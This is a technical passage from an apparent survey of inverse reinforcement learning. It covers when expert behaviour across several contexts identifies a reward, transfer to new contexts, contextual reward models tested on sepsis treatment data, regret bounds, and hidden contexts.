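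Cao and colleagues tested this numerically with 10 states, 5 actions and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. Given only one expert's policy, their optimiser found rewards that reproduced the behaviour but were wrong. Given both policies, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from each of six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. They also prove that two discount factors always suffice in a version of Kalman's problem, where the action shifts a real-valued state linearly and the reward is quadratic. The method is difficult to use in practice because the analyst must know both discount factors.

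As Rolland and colleagues point out, the same rank condition determines whether one expert in one context is enough to identify a reward that does not depend on the action. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues give an equivalent condition that one can check on a diagram of the transitions. Two states are linked if some state leads to one of them under one action and to the other under another action, or if a chain of such links connects them. The data identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. A process that alternates between clinic weeks and home weeks fails this condition. The doctor's decisions do not affect when the patient is at home, so adding a constant to the reward of every home state does not change those decisions.

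A deadline can serve as a second context, because an expert with a fixed number of decisions behaves differently as fewer future rewards remain. Suppose the expert in the working context makes only two decisions, starts in state 1, and receives nothing after the second. Under the uneven reward, the last decision depends only on immediate rewards, so the expert chooses "move" with probability 0.73 in state 1 and 0.27 in state 2. At the first decision, the lower value of the state that "move" leads to cancels its immediate advantage, so the probability is 0.50. The shift in state 1's log odds from 0 at the first decision to 1 at the last again shows that state 1 is worth 2 more than state 2 with one decision left. Under the flat reward, all these probabilities would be 0.50.

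Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that a deadline can make rewards identifiable when the dynamics are deterministic and no reward follows the last decision. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics and to any known final reward. Their theorem requires that the expert can reach every state by the time of the last decision, and that different sequences of actions spread the expected time across states in n linearly independent ways. In a deterministic problem where the expert can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, d + 1 decisions are enough (two in the example). If no action keeps the expert in the starting state, cycles can also make the reward identifiable. With three states, where A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads to A, there are cycles of lengths 2 and 3 through A, and the theorem guarantees identification with seven decisions.

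These results require the reward to stay the same over time. If it can change at every step, Cao and colleagues show that the value function can again be chosen freely at every step before the last. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) propose looking for the explanation with the fewest changes in the reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, keeps each reward constant for as many steps as the policy allows, and provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. But several rewards may achieve that number, and the preference for few changes comes from the analyst, so if a patient's priorities shift every month, the method will understate how often they change.

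### Contexts that are almost the same

The rank test gives a yes or a no, but real data contain errors. Suppose that in the faulty context "move" fails in state 1 only once in a hundred attempts. The rank is still 3, so the reward is identifiable with perfect data. Under the flat reward, the expert would now choose "move" in state 1 with probability 0.500, compared with 0.502 under the uneven reward. The analyst would need about 280,000 observed choices for that gap to reach twice the standard error.

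Cao and colleagues use the singular values of the stacked matrix, which describe how much it stretches vectors in different directions, to measure the problem. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the constants. If the second smallest is much smaller than the largest, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

Errors in the dynamics can even turn a no into a yes. If an analyst estimates the same random transitions twice from separate samples, the two estimates will differ a little, and the matrix may reach full rank purely because of noise. Rolland and colleagues give a safeguard. Let ε bound the error in each estimated transition matrix, measured by the most it can stretch a vector of length 1, and let σ be the second smallest singular value of the stacked matrix built from the estimates. (Their theorem has "eigenvalue" here, but the proof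 uses singular values.) The true dynamics pass the rank test if

σ > ε √(2k) · max(γ_x, γ_y).

In the two-state example, the factor after ε equals 1. When "move" always fails in state 1, σ is about 0.30, so crude estimates suffice. When it fails once in a hundred attempts, σ is at most 0.005. The error bound in the same paper is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so certifying the second case would take around 3,600 times as much data as the first. Passing this stricter test guarantees only that the reward is identifiable, and the estimate of it may still be poor.

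### Variables that no action can influence

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many contexts are observed. Economists call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Weather and stock prices are typical examples. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains such a variable, no number of experts in different environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each.

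The reason is that an amount c(e) can be added to every reward earned while the exogenous variable has the value e without changing behaviour. For example, a farmer might earn a bonus of 5 on each rainy day. No action changes how often it rains, so the expected bonus is the same under every policy and the farmer's behaviour does not change. Each value of the variable therefore contributes one free constant to the equations. The alternating clinic and home weeks are a special case, since the weeks alternate regardless of the actions taken.

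A context that stays fixed for the whole episode is the simplest kind of exogenous variable, because its next value always equals its current one. It does not make a context-free reward harder to identify. If the reward may depend on the context, however, adding any function c(x) of the context to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every context, so c(x) cannot be identified from behaviour.

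This ambiguity is harmless when the aim is to choose actions within each context. Adding 5 to every reward from treating older patients does not change which treatment is best for them. It is also harmless when the mix of contexts changes from ρ_e to ρ_o, since every policy's value at deployment changes by the same amount. The ambiguity matters when comparing contexts. A hospital deciding which age group to admit would need c(x), and so would anyone asking which group is better off. It also matters if a new environment lets the agent influence the context. For example, knowing how a farmer works on wet and dry days does not tell us how much the farmer would pay to move somewhere drier.

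Restricting the reward can remove these free constants. Suppose that r(s,a) is a weighted sum of d known, linearly independent features. Rolland and colleagues add columns for the features to the stacked matrix. They show that if some combination of the features is constant across all states and actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the extended matrix has rank 2n + d − 1. If no combination is constant, a rank of 2n + d is enough to recover the reward exactly.

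Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state combines the firm's capital with its exogenous productivity, and each takes 20 values. Two firms with the same reward faced productivity shocks of different volatility. The stacked matrix had rank 552, far below the required 799. Productivity accounts for only 20 of the 248 free directions this leaves, so most of the ambiguity must come from something else, probably the fact that the two environments differ only in volatility. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the rank of the extended matrix was 803, exactly 2·400 + 3, and they recovered the weights. This worked only because the true reward in the simulation had that form.

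### Transfer without full identification

Predicting behaviour in a new context z may not require knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues say that contexts x and y generalise to z if every reward that fits the experts in x and y also produces the optimal policy in z. To test this, they add a block for z to the stacked matrix, which introduces n unknowns, the values of the states in z. If the rank rises by exactly n, the new equations determine those values and restrict nothing else. Observing an expert in z would then rule out none of the rewards that fit the experts in x and y, so those rewards must all predict the same behaviour in z. If the rank rises by more than n, observing the expert in z would rule out some of those rewards because they predict its behaviour wrongly.

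In the two-state example, seeing the working context twice, and no other context, gives a rank of 2. Adding the faulty context raises the rank to 5, an increase of 3, but the theorem allows only 2. This excess corresponds to the disagreement between the predictions of 0.50 and 0.73. Seeing both the working and faulty contexts gives a rank of 3. Any third context then raises it to 5, an increase of 2, so the prediction is safe.

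The test is useful when full identification is impossible. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid while a wind, drawn at random at each step, pushed it one extra cell. The wind is exogenous, so the reward could never be fully identified. Yet after four experts with different wind distributions, a fifth added no information about the reward, and a reward fitted to the four produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take. This is plausible because, with four directions, any wind distribution is a weighted combination of four sufficiently different ones. The investment model gave a similar result. Despite the 248 free directions, a reward fitted to the two observed firms generalised to a third with much greater volatility.

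Demonstrations under two discount factors in one environment generalise to every other discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the order in which that action and any other are taken does not affect where the agent ends up. An action that leaves the state unchanged always meets this condition. If no action meets it, generalisation can fail, and the paper gives a counterexample with three states and two actions.

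Like the first rank test, this one does not measure how close a condition is to holding or failing. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer measure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used in 2024. In each context, the reward changes that the expert's behaviour cannot reveal form a linear subspace. The angles between two contexts' subspaces show how well a reward learned in one will transfer to the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give sufficient conditions for transfer when the analyst has demonstrations instead of the exact policy, provided the expert visits the states often enough.

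The rewards in the two-state example can be written as a vector in the order (1,stay), (1,move), (2,stay), (2,move). Apart from the constant, which neither context determines, demonstrations in the working context cannot reveal changes along (1, 3, −1, −3), and those in the faulty context cannot reveal changes along (3, 3, −1, −5). The angle between these directions is about 19 degrees. If "move" fails only once in a hundred attempts, the angle is about 0.14 degrees. Because the directions then nearly coincide, a reward learned in the working context would transfer almost perfectly to the faulty one, and observing the faulty one would add almost no information.

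Demonstrations often come from only one source, such as a closed test track, and there is one target, such as city streets. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by anchoring the average reward of a reference policy. They then compare two methods. The modular method estimates the reward on the track and plugs it into the planning problem for the streets, so any error in the estimate passes directly into the plan. The coupled method solves the track and street equations together, so small errors in the track equations largely cancel. Hao and colleagues prove that both methods have the same target when data are unlimited, which means that coupling reduces sampling error but cannot correct a wrong anchor.

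### Choosing which contexts to observe

An analyst who can choose the contexts in which to observe the expert may need only a few, rather than many arbitrary ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this case for an exactly optimal expert and a reward that depends only on the state. According to Cao and colleagues, observing the expert in suitably chosen environments identifies such a reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

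A simple example shows why choosing the environments helps so much with this kind of expert. Suppose poor health has reward 0, good health has reward 1, and moderate health has an unknown reward u between them. The analyst builds an environment with two treatments. One always leads to moderate health, and the other leads to good health with probability p and to poor health otherwise. The patient's health does not change afterward. The expert prefers the first treatment when u > p. If the analyst starts with p = 0.5 and halves the remaining interval each time, ten environments are enough to locate u to within 0.001. Ten environments that all had p near 0.5 would reveal little more than the first.

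An analyst can rarely design environments freely. Villin and colleagues assume a fixed list of contexts with known dynamics, such as the settings of a driving simulator, where the setting is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. The expert is entropy-regularised and makes a limited number of decisions per episode, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method first goes through the contexts in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the context where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain.

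They prove that the loss from acting on the learned reward, in the worst context on the list, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward can be learned from the listed contexts, not on the number of contexts. Their bound for taking the contexts in turn does grow with the number of contexts, because that approach keeps returning to contexts that provide no new information.

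One experiment used a list of 100 small mazes with the same goals but different walls. Choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. This version has given the best results so far, but it has no guarantee because it omits the first phase, which the proof requires. The full method fell behind at first and caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues conclude that their first phase is longer than necessary.

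The active rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Such a context is still informative because the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

A second experiment used lists of ten contexts with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new contexts and recorded the worst loss, shown here multiplied by 100. The first column gives results for lists whose contexts all differ from one another to a similar degree, and the second for lists in which some contexts are close together and others are isolated.

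| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One context, inferring the reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One context, behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the list was evenly diverse, most of the gain came from using several contexts, and choosing among them added little. On the uneven lists, taking turns did hardly better than copying the expert's behaviour from a single context, while active choice did clearly better. With only one context, inferring a reward did worse than behaviour cloning in both columns. The expected advantage of a reward in transferring better than a copied policy appeared only when the demonstrations came from more than one context.

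A teacher who already knows the reward can choose contexts more directly. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback from a perfectly rational teacher as an inequality that the reward must satisfy. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until it has covered all those available, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. In tests on small gridworlds, demonstrations from about four environments on average were enough for the learner to act optimally in ten environments it had never seen. The same amount of feedback, spread at random over about five environments, left the learner performing clearly worse than optimal. Because the number of environments was almost the same, the benefit came from which environments and demonstrations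 the algorithm selected. The result indicates how few contexts can suffice, but an analyst who does not know the reward cannot use this algorithm to find them.

No method of choosing contexts can make up for a list that lacks the right ones. For a context outside the list, Villin and colleagues' bound has a second term, which depends on how strongly the best policy in that context responds to aspects of the reward that no listed context reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term.

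## Rewards that change with a known context

Different patients can need different treatment goals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019), Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues give the example of blood pressure, whose healthy range depends on age and weight. The reward r(s,a,x) then depends on the context x, so comparing two contexts no longer eliminates the reward from the equations, unlike when all contexts shared one reward.

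If the reward can vary freely between contexts, each context is a separate inverse problem. For an entropy-regularised expert, Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives

r(s,a,x) = λ log π(a|s,x) + v(s,x) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,x) v(s',x),

where v(s,x) is a free number for each state and each context. Ten states and fifty contexts leave 500 free numbers. In a context missing from the data, even the policy is unknown, because two models can agree on every recorded context and have opposite rewards in the next one. Records of patients aged 60 and 62 imply nothing about a patient aged 61 unless the analyst assumes some link between contexts and rewards.

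### A linear link

Suppose each patient needs one decision between treatments B and C, and the context x = (x₁, x₂) describes two traits. The reward of B exceeds that of C by w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with unknown weights w. The records cover patients with only the first trait, x = (1,0), and patients with only the second, x = (0,1). The learner has to treat a patient with both, x = (1,1).

An exactly optimal expert chooses B at (1,0) and C at (0,1), so w₁ is at least 0 and w₂ is at most 0. Their sum decides the choice at (1,1), and it can have either sign. The weights (2,−1) and (1,−2) both fit the data, but at (1,1) the first pair favours B and the second favours C.

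Now suppose the expert is entropy-regularised with λ = 1 and chooses B with probability 0.88 at (1,0) and 0.27 at (0,1). The log-odds of B are 2 and −1, so w = (2,−1). At (1,1) the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so the expert would choose B with probability 0.73.

Demonstrations from an exactly optimal expert can also answer the question, but only if the contexts are more varied. With weights (2,−1) and both traits positive, the expert switches from B to C when x₂ exceeds 2x₁. Recorded contexts close to the line x₂ = 2x₁ on both sides determine the ratio of the weights, and therefore the best treatment for every patient. The size of the weights remains unknown.

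The calculation for the entropy-regularised expert extends to sequential problems whose dynamics do not depend on the context. Let r(s,a,x) = Σ_i x_i r_i(s,a) for p traits, and suppose the data include p linearly independent contexts. If two rewards of this form both fit the expert's behaviour, they differ in each recorded context by a shaping term v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s'). Every other context is a weighted sum of the recorded ones, so the two rewards differ there by the same weighted sum of shaping terms. Because the dynamics are the same in every context, this sum is also a shaping term and does not affect behaviour. The data therefore identify the expert's policy in every context, although each r_i still has one free number per state.

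This argument fails if the dynamics also change with the context, because a shaping term that cancels under one set of dynamics may not cancel under another. An analyst would then need an extra condition, similar to the rank condition for shared rewards.

The expert must also be equally consistent in every context, or the analyst must know how λ varies. Suppose λ is 1 at (1,0) but 2 at (0,1). The log-odds of −1 at (0,1) then imply w₂ = −2, so the two treatments are equally good at (1,1) and the prediction drops from 0.73 to 0.50. An unknown λ only changes the units of the reward within one context, but here the difference in λ between contexts changes the predicted behaviour.

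### Contextual inverse reinforcement learning

Belogolovsky and colleagues turn the linear link into a learning method. Each state has q known features φ(s), and the reward is

r(s,x) = xᵀ W φ(s),

where W is an unknown table of weights with one row for each of the p entries of x. In their driving simulator, for example, the features describe speed, collisions and leaving the road. The context sets the priorities, so an ambulance may value speed and tolerate driving off-road, while a bus puts safety first. The dynamics are also linear in the context, and the analyst knows them. The entries of x are non-negative and add up to 1, which keeps the transition probabilities valid. The expert is exactly optimal in every context.

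For a policy π, let μ_x(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature in context x. The method looks for a W that minimises

L(W) = E_x max_π xᵀ W ( μ_x(π) − μ_x(π_e) ),

with x drawn from ρ_e. This is the expert's average shortfall if W were the true map: how much more reward someone could collect, according to W, by not acting like the expert. It is never negative, and it is zero at the true map. It is also convex, because for each context it is a maximum of functions that are linear in W, so gradient-style methods do not get stuck in local minima.

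Each step of the main algorithm draws a context, computes the best policy under the current W, and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. If the policy drives faster than the expert would in this context, the algorithm lowers the weight on speed in proportion to the entries of x. The algorithm returns the average of all the tables it has produced. After T steps, the loss is at most of order 1/√T. One expert trajectory per context is enough to estimate the difference in feature totals, apart from a small error from cutting trajectories short.

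A small loss means that the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, but the learner may still do poorly under the true reward. If W is zero, for example, every policy is optimal, so the loss is zero. Fixing the scale of W does not solve this problem. In the paper's grid world, each cell has its own feature, so a W whose entries are all equal gives every cell the same reward and also has zero loss.

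The learner's true performance can still be bounded if it acts on each table in turn. Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, recounts the argument, which is due to Bärmann and colleagues. Let W* be the true map, W_t the table at step t and μ_t the feature totals of the learner's policy at that step. Then

xᵀW*(μ_e − μ_t) + xᵀW_t(μ_t − μ_e) = xᵀ(W_t − W*)(μ_t − μ_e).

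The first term is the learner's true shortfall and the second is the expert's shortfall under W_t, and neither can be negative. Standard results for projected gradient steps bound the sum of the right-hand side over T steps by a multiple of √T, so the learner's average true shortfall is at most of order 1/√T. A constant reward does no lasting harm here, because if the learner breaks ties badly, its feature totals differ from the expert's and the next step changes W.

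Belogolovsky and colleagues' second algorithm bounds the true shortfall directly, but it needs more from the expert. It keeps an ellipsoid of candidate maps and acts on the one at the centre. Whenever the resulting policy falls short by more than ε, the expert gives a demonstration that rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. Each cut shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor but never removes a small box around the true map, so the number of cuts is at most of order p²q² log(pq/((1−γ)ε)).

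This bound limits the number of mistakes but does not imply that the algorithm finds W*. In the treatment example, a learner with weights (1,−2) makes no mistakes at (1,0) or (0,1), even if the true weights are (2,−1). If every patient has one of these two contexts, the expert never corrects the learner and its weights stay wrong.

### The sepsis experiment

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the approach on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first used the records to build a simulator whose true reward they knew. The learned rewards produced policies that achieved nearly the expert's value on new patients, while often choosing different actions. Behaviour cloning matched the expert's actions almost perfectly on the training patients but needed far more data to do well on new ones.

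They then used the clinicians' real decisions for 14,591 patients. The context had seven entries, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. The action, chosen every four hours, was one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The true reward was unknown, so they could only measure how often each method predicted the clinician's choice for patients outside the training data.

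| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear map from context to reward | 45% |
| Neural network from context to reward | 84% |
| Behaviour cloning with a neural network | 73% |

The linear map, the only one the theory covers, did worst by a wide margin. The network's success shows that a reward that depends on context can predict doses well, but the network may not have found the clinicians' reward, since many rewards lead to the same choices.

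Belogolovsky and colleagues also conclude that physicians personalise treatment to the context, but the evidence for this is weaker. All three methods received the context, so comparing them does not test whether it matters, and two earlier methods cited in their paper had reached about 80% on similar data.

### When the mix of recorded contexts changes

Covariate shift is harmless if every context at deployment also appears in the expert data. Suppose a quarter of the expert's patients had low blood pressure and more than half of the learner's do. If the records include blood pressure, the learner knows what the expert does in each group and can do the same, with no assumed link. If the records omit it, the shift can matter a lot. With finite data, however, the learner can still do badly in rare contexts. The loss L(W) is an average over ρ_e, so the shortfall in a context that makes up 1%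 of the expert data can be up to 100 times the average.

Predicting the policy in contexts that are new at deployment requires an assumption linking reward to context. If the linear form is right, the dynamics do not depend on context and the recorded contexts span the space, then data from an entropy-regularised expert determine the policy in every new context, so any shift is harmless in principle. The effect of sampling error still grows with distance from the recorded contexts. In the treatment example, an error of 0.2 in each weight produces an error in the log-odds of up to 0.4 at (1,1) and up to 2 at (5,5).

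If the recorded contexts do not span the space, the learner can handle only some shifts in context. Suppose the two traits always occurred together in the expert's patients, so that every recorded context was a multiple of (1,1). The data then determine w₁ + w₂ but neither weight separately. The learner can treat new patients if the traits still occur together, but has no basis for treating a patient with only one of them.

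A weaker assumption than linearity gives a weaker guarantee. If two contexts have the same dynamics and their rewards differ by at most ε, then the total discounted reward of any policy differs between them by at most ε/(1−γ). Copying the expert's policy from one context to the other therefore reduces total discounted reward by at most 2ε/(1−γ) compared with the optimal policy. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove similar bounds, with an extra term for dynamics that vary with the context. These bounds are useful for new patients who resemble recorded ones, but much less useful for others.

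The data may not reveal that the linear form is wrong. Suppose the true advantage of B is 2x₁ − x₂ − 3x₁x₂, because the treatment is harmful for patients with both traits. At (1,0) and (0,1) the last term is zero, so the linear model fits perfectly there. At (1,1) it predicts B with probability 0.73, while the expert would choose B with probability 0.12.

Adding patients with both traits to the records reveals the error but doesn't fix it, because no linear map fits all three contexts. The best fit depends on how common each context is. The table shows the log-odds of B from a least-squares fit that weights each context by its share of the data.

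| Context | Expert | Linear fit, equal shares | Linear fit, 5% of patients at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| (0,1) | −1 | −2.00 | −1.26 |
| (1,1) | −2 | −1.00 | 0.48 |

When the expert's patients are split equally among the contexts, the fitted model still favours the right treatment in every context. When only 5% of them have both traits, it favours the wrong treatment for that group, and the resulting loss is large if such patients are common at deployment. An analyst who treated each context separately would have found the right treatment for them from the same records.

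A more flexible model reduces this risk within the range of the data. In one of Belogolovsky and colleagues' simulations, the true reward switches abruptly at a certain age, and a neural network trained on patients from both sides of the threshold generalised well to new patients. But the test patients came from the same population as the training patients, so the result does not show how the network would perform on patients from a different population.

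### Acting well without knowing the objective

If the aim is only to make good decisions, the learner can stop trying to identify the weights and instead limit the loss from not knowing them. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) take this approach in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*. Their learner sees past problems, each with its own options and context, and the expert's choice in each. One fixed vector of weights, scaled to length 1, explains all the choices. Their example is a system that advises junior doctors. A senior doctor later reviews each case and records the right treatment, but nobody records how the patient fared.

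Several weight vectors may be consistent with the past choices. Besbes and colleagues recommend acting on the one whose largest angle to any other vector in this set is as small as possible, which they call the circumcentre. If that largest angle, α, is below 90 degrees, the loss on any new problem is at most sin α, where the worst possible loss is 1. They also show that for every α there are sets of possible weights for which no method can guarantee a smaller loss.

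For the exactly optimal expert in the treatment example, the possible weights fill the quadrant with w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0. Its circumcentre points along (1,−1), which is 45 degrees from each edge, so the loss is at most sin 45° ≈ 0.71. The worst case is a patient with both traits. The circumcentre gives both treatments the same value for this patient, so the learner may pick C, which loses 0.71 if x is scaled to length 1 and the true weights are (1,0). If the expert then treats one such patient and chooses B, that choice rules out half of the quadrant, α falls to 22.5 degrees and the bound on the loss falls to 0.38.

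Besbes and colleagues also study a learner who sees the expert's answer after every decision. The learner aims for small regret, the total loss over T rounds compared with always choosing optimally. Using the circumcentre each time can fail badly because it may lie on the edge of the set of possible weights. An adversary can then pose problems on which the learner incurs a loss but the expert's answer rules out almost none of the possible weights. Besbes and colleagues instead enclose the set in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and base each decision on the cone's centre. With N unknown weights, regret then grows no faster than N⁴ log T.

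Later work has improved this considerably. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that total expected regret can stay below a constant multiple of √N for any number of rounds, and that no method can improve on √N by more than a constant factor. This result is mainly theoretical for now, because no fast implementation is known and the proven constant is about two million, which makes the bound informative only after roughly a million rounds. Sakaue credits Cai and colleagues with an algorithm that needs little computation and has regret of order N.

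These results also apply to sequential problems, because a policy's value is linear in its feature totals. The learner recommends a policy, and the expert replies with the feature totals of a better one. Sakaue's paper on contextual recommendation covers a linear map from contexts to weights much like Belogolovsky and colleagues', with N equal to the number of entries in the map. It also allows for experts' mistakes, which add a term to the bound that grows with the square root of their total shortfall. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) refines that bound. Both bounds compare the learner with what the expert actually did, so a learner can meet them and still repeat a poor expert's errors.

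Low regret doesn't require identifying the weights. If only patients with the first trait arrive, the learner never finds out w₂ and doesn't need to. If patients with both traits start arriving later, the learner may treat some of them wrongly, but the expert's corrections keep the total loss within the bound. Without those corrections, only the guarantee based on α remains.

### Sharing structure across many rewards

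Sometimes the recorded context is only a label, such as a user's name, with no measured traits to build a linear map from. Researchers can then use multi-task inverse reinforcement learning to look for structure that the users' rewards or policies share. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) assume that all users face the same dynamics. They arrange the log-odds of each action against a reference action in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each state and action. They assume this table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of a few basic rows shared by all users.

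This can reveal what a user would do in a state that the user never visited. Suppose there are two users, two states and two actions. The first user's log-odds of choosing the first action are 2 in the first state and 1 in the second. The second user's are 4 in the first state and unknown in the second. If the table of log-odds has rank one, the second user's row must be twice the first user's, so the missing entry is 2 and the second user would choose the first action there with probability 0.88. If both users had log-odds of 0 in the first state, the missing entry could be anything. Tran and colleagues' general condition rules out such cases. Among other things, it requires that the users who visit each state together show all the underlying patterns.

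They tested this condition by deleting data in simulations. Removing observations from the users who were most informative about one pattern increased the error along that pattern more than removing the same number of other observations did. This is good evidence that the variety of users matters as well as the amount of data.

Assuming low rank makes it possible to fill in missing policies, but the reward still has a free number for each state and user. Tran and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming that they know a reference policy's average reward in every state and that it is the same for all users. Their guarantees for new environments depend on this assumption. In a simulated recommender system that increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre, their method's performance did not fall as users moved into states they had rarely visited. Two methods without shared structure lost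 about 17 percentage points of return for each additional 10% of time spent in such states. All the experiments used synthetic users whose rewards had only four underlying dimensions, which suits the method. The method still cannot make predictions for a user with no demonstrations, because nothing determines the weights of that user's row.

*Context Matters* (2025) instead proposes that a person's preferences stay fixed while the context changes how much each feature of the reward matters. A robot can ignore a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one, even though its user values safety over efficiency in both cases. The method learns the preferences and the effect of context separately by asking people to compare pairs of options. In a study with 12 participants, people used it to teach a robot their own preferences. Comparisons chosen for this purpose can separate the effect of context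 from the underlying preference, which ordinary demonstrations may not do.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that does not need context labels. It trains one neural network to infer a context from a demonstration and another to compute a reward from that context. Because the second network could learn to compute the same reward for every context, the training objective favours rewards that lead to behaviour from which the context can be inferred. To infer the reward for a new task, the method needs one demonstration of that task instead of a recorded context.

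## Hidden contexts: different policies with the same stationary distribution

Records often omit the context. Tennenholtz and colleagues mention as reasons privacy constraints, systems whose features keep changing, and information that the expert had but nobody wrote down. In the setting they study, the expert saw the context and acted optimally given it, the data omit it, and the learner will see it at deployment. For example, a hospital that never recorded blood pressure may start measuring it when introducing a treatment recommendation system. The learner can discover the new environment's dynamics by acting in it, but it never sees a reward.

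In the simplest case, contexts have the same distribution in the expert data and at deployment, ρ_e = ρ_o, and the learner knows this distribution. An unknown or shifted ρ_e only makes the problem harder.

When no context is hidden, a learner can imitate the expert by matching its occupancy distribution. With hidden contexts, it can only match the marginal occupancy, which very different policies may share.

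### A policy and its reversal

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate this with three states. Every episode starts in state A, where action b leads to state B and action c leads to state C. The agent then stays in B or C whatever it does. There are two contexts, x1 and x2. Each step in B earns a reward of 1 in x1, each step in C earns a reward of 1 in x2, and all other steps earn 0.

The best policy takes b in x1 and c in x2. The expert's actions after leaving A don't affect the reward, so we assume it repeats b in B and c in C. With γ = 0.5, the first step has half the total weight and the later steps share the other half, so this policy has value 0.5. Its reversal takes c in x1 and b in x2, and also repeats b in B and c in C. It never earns any reward, so it is a catastrophic policy.

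Suppose the two contexts are equally likely. Under both the expert's policy and its reversal, half of the episodes go to B and half go to C, so the pairs (A,b), (A,c), (B,b) and (C,c) each have a marginal occupancy of 0.25. (The paper's printed formula does not split the weight of A between the two actions, but correcting this does not change the argument.) In this example, even whole trajectories would not distinguish the two policies, because both produce the same two trajectories equally often.

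The learner can't dismiss the reversal as a bad policy without knowing the reward. Under the reward 1 − r, the reversal earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1, the highest possible. The expert's policy earns 1 only at A, so its value is 0.5, the lowest possible. Each policy is therefore the best under one reward and the worst under the other, and both rewards fit the data.

Recording the expert's rewards would not identify the expert's policy either. Suppose a third reward is 1 at C in context x1 and at B in context x2, and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, an expert who follows the reversal receives 0 at A and 1 at every later step, as the original expert does under r. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) studies data of this kind, with rewards but no contexts, and likewise concludes that the expert's context-dependent policy is unidentifiable.

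Sorting the episodes into groups is easier than identifying each group's context. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the reward in each episode that makes the recorded actions optimal. In their experiments, these changes separated episodes with different hidden contexts. Here the method could separate the episodes that go to B from those that go to C, but the learner would still not know which group had context x1. Benac and colleagues don't need these labels because they aim only to measure how much information may be missing.

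### When one context is more common

Now suppose x1 has probability 0.9. The expert goes to B in 90% of episodes, while the reversal would go there in only 10%. If the expert always does the same thing in the same context, the larger group of episodes must come from x1. Without that assumption, other policies still fit. For example, a policy that takes b with probability 8/9 in x1 and always takes b in x2 goes to B with probability 0.9 · 8/9 + 0.1 = 0.9.

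| | Expert | Reversal | Stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of (A,b) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Occupancy of (A,c) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Occupancy of (B,b) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Occupancy of (C,c) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Value under r | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The stochastic policy keeps most of the value because it is nearly right in the common context. In x2 it does the opposite of the expert and earns nothing.

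In a single choice between two actions, a deterministic policy takes b in some set of contexts, and the share of episodes with b is the total probability of that set. Two deterministic policies are therefore indistinguishable only if their sets happen to have exactly the same total probability. With context probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, taking b only in the first context gives the same share as taking it only in the other two. With 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20, no two sets have the same total, so the policy can be inferred from the share.

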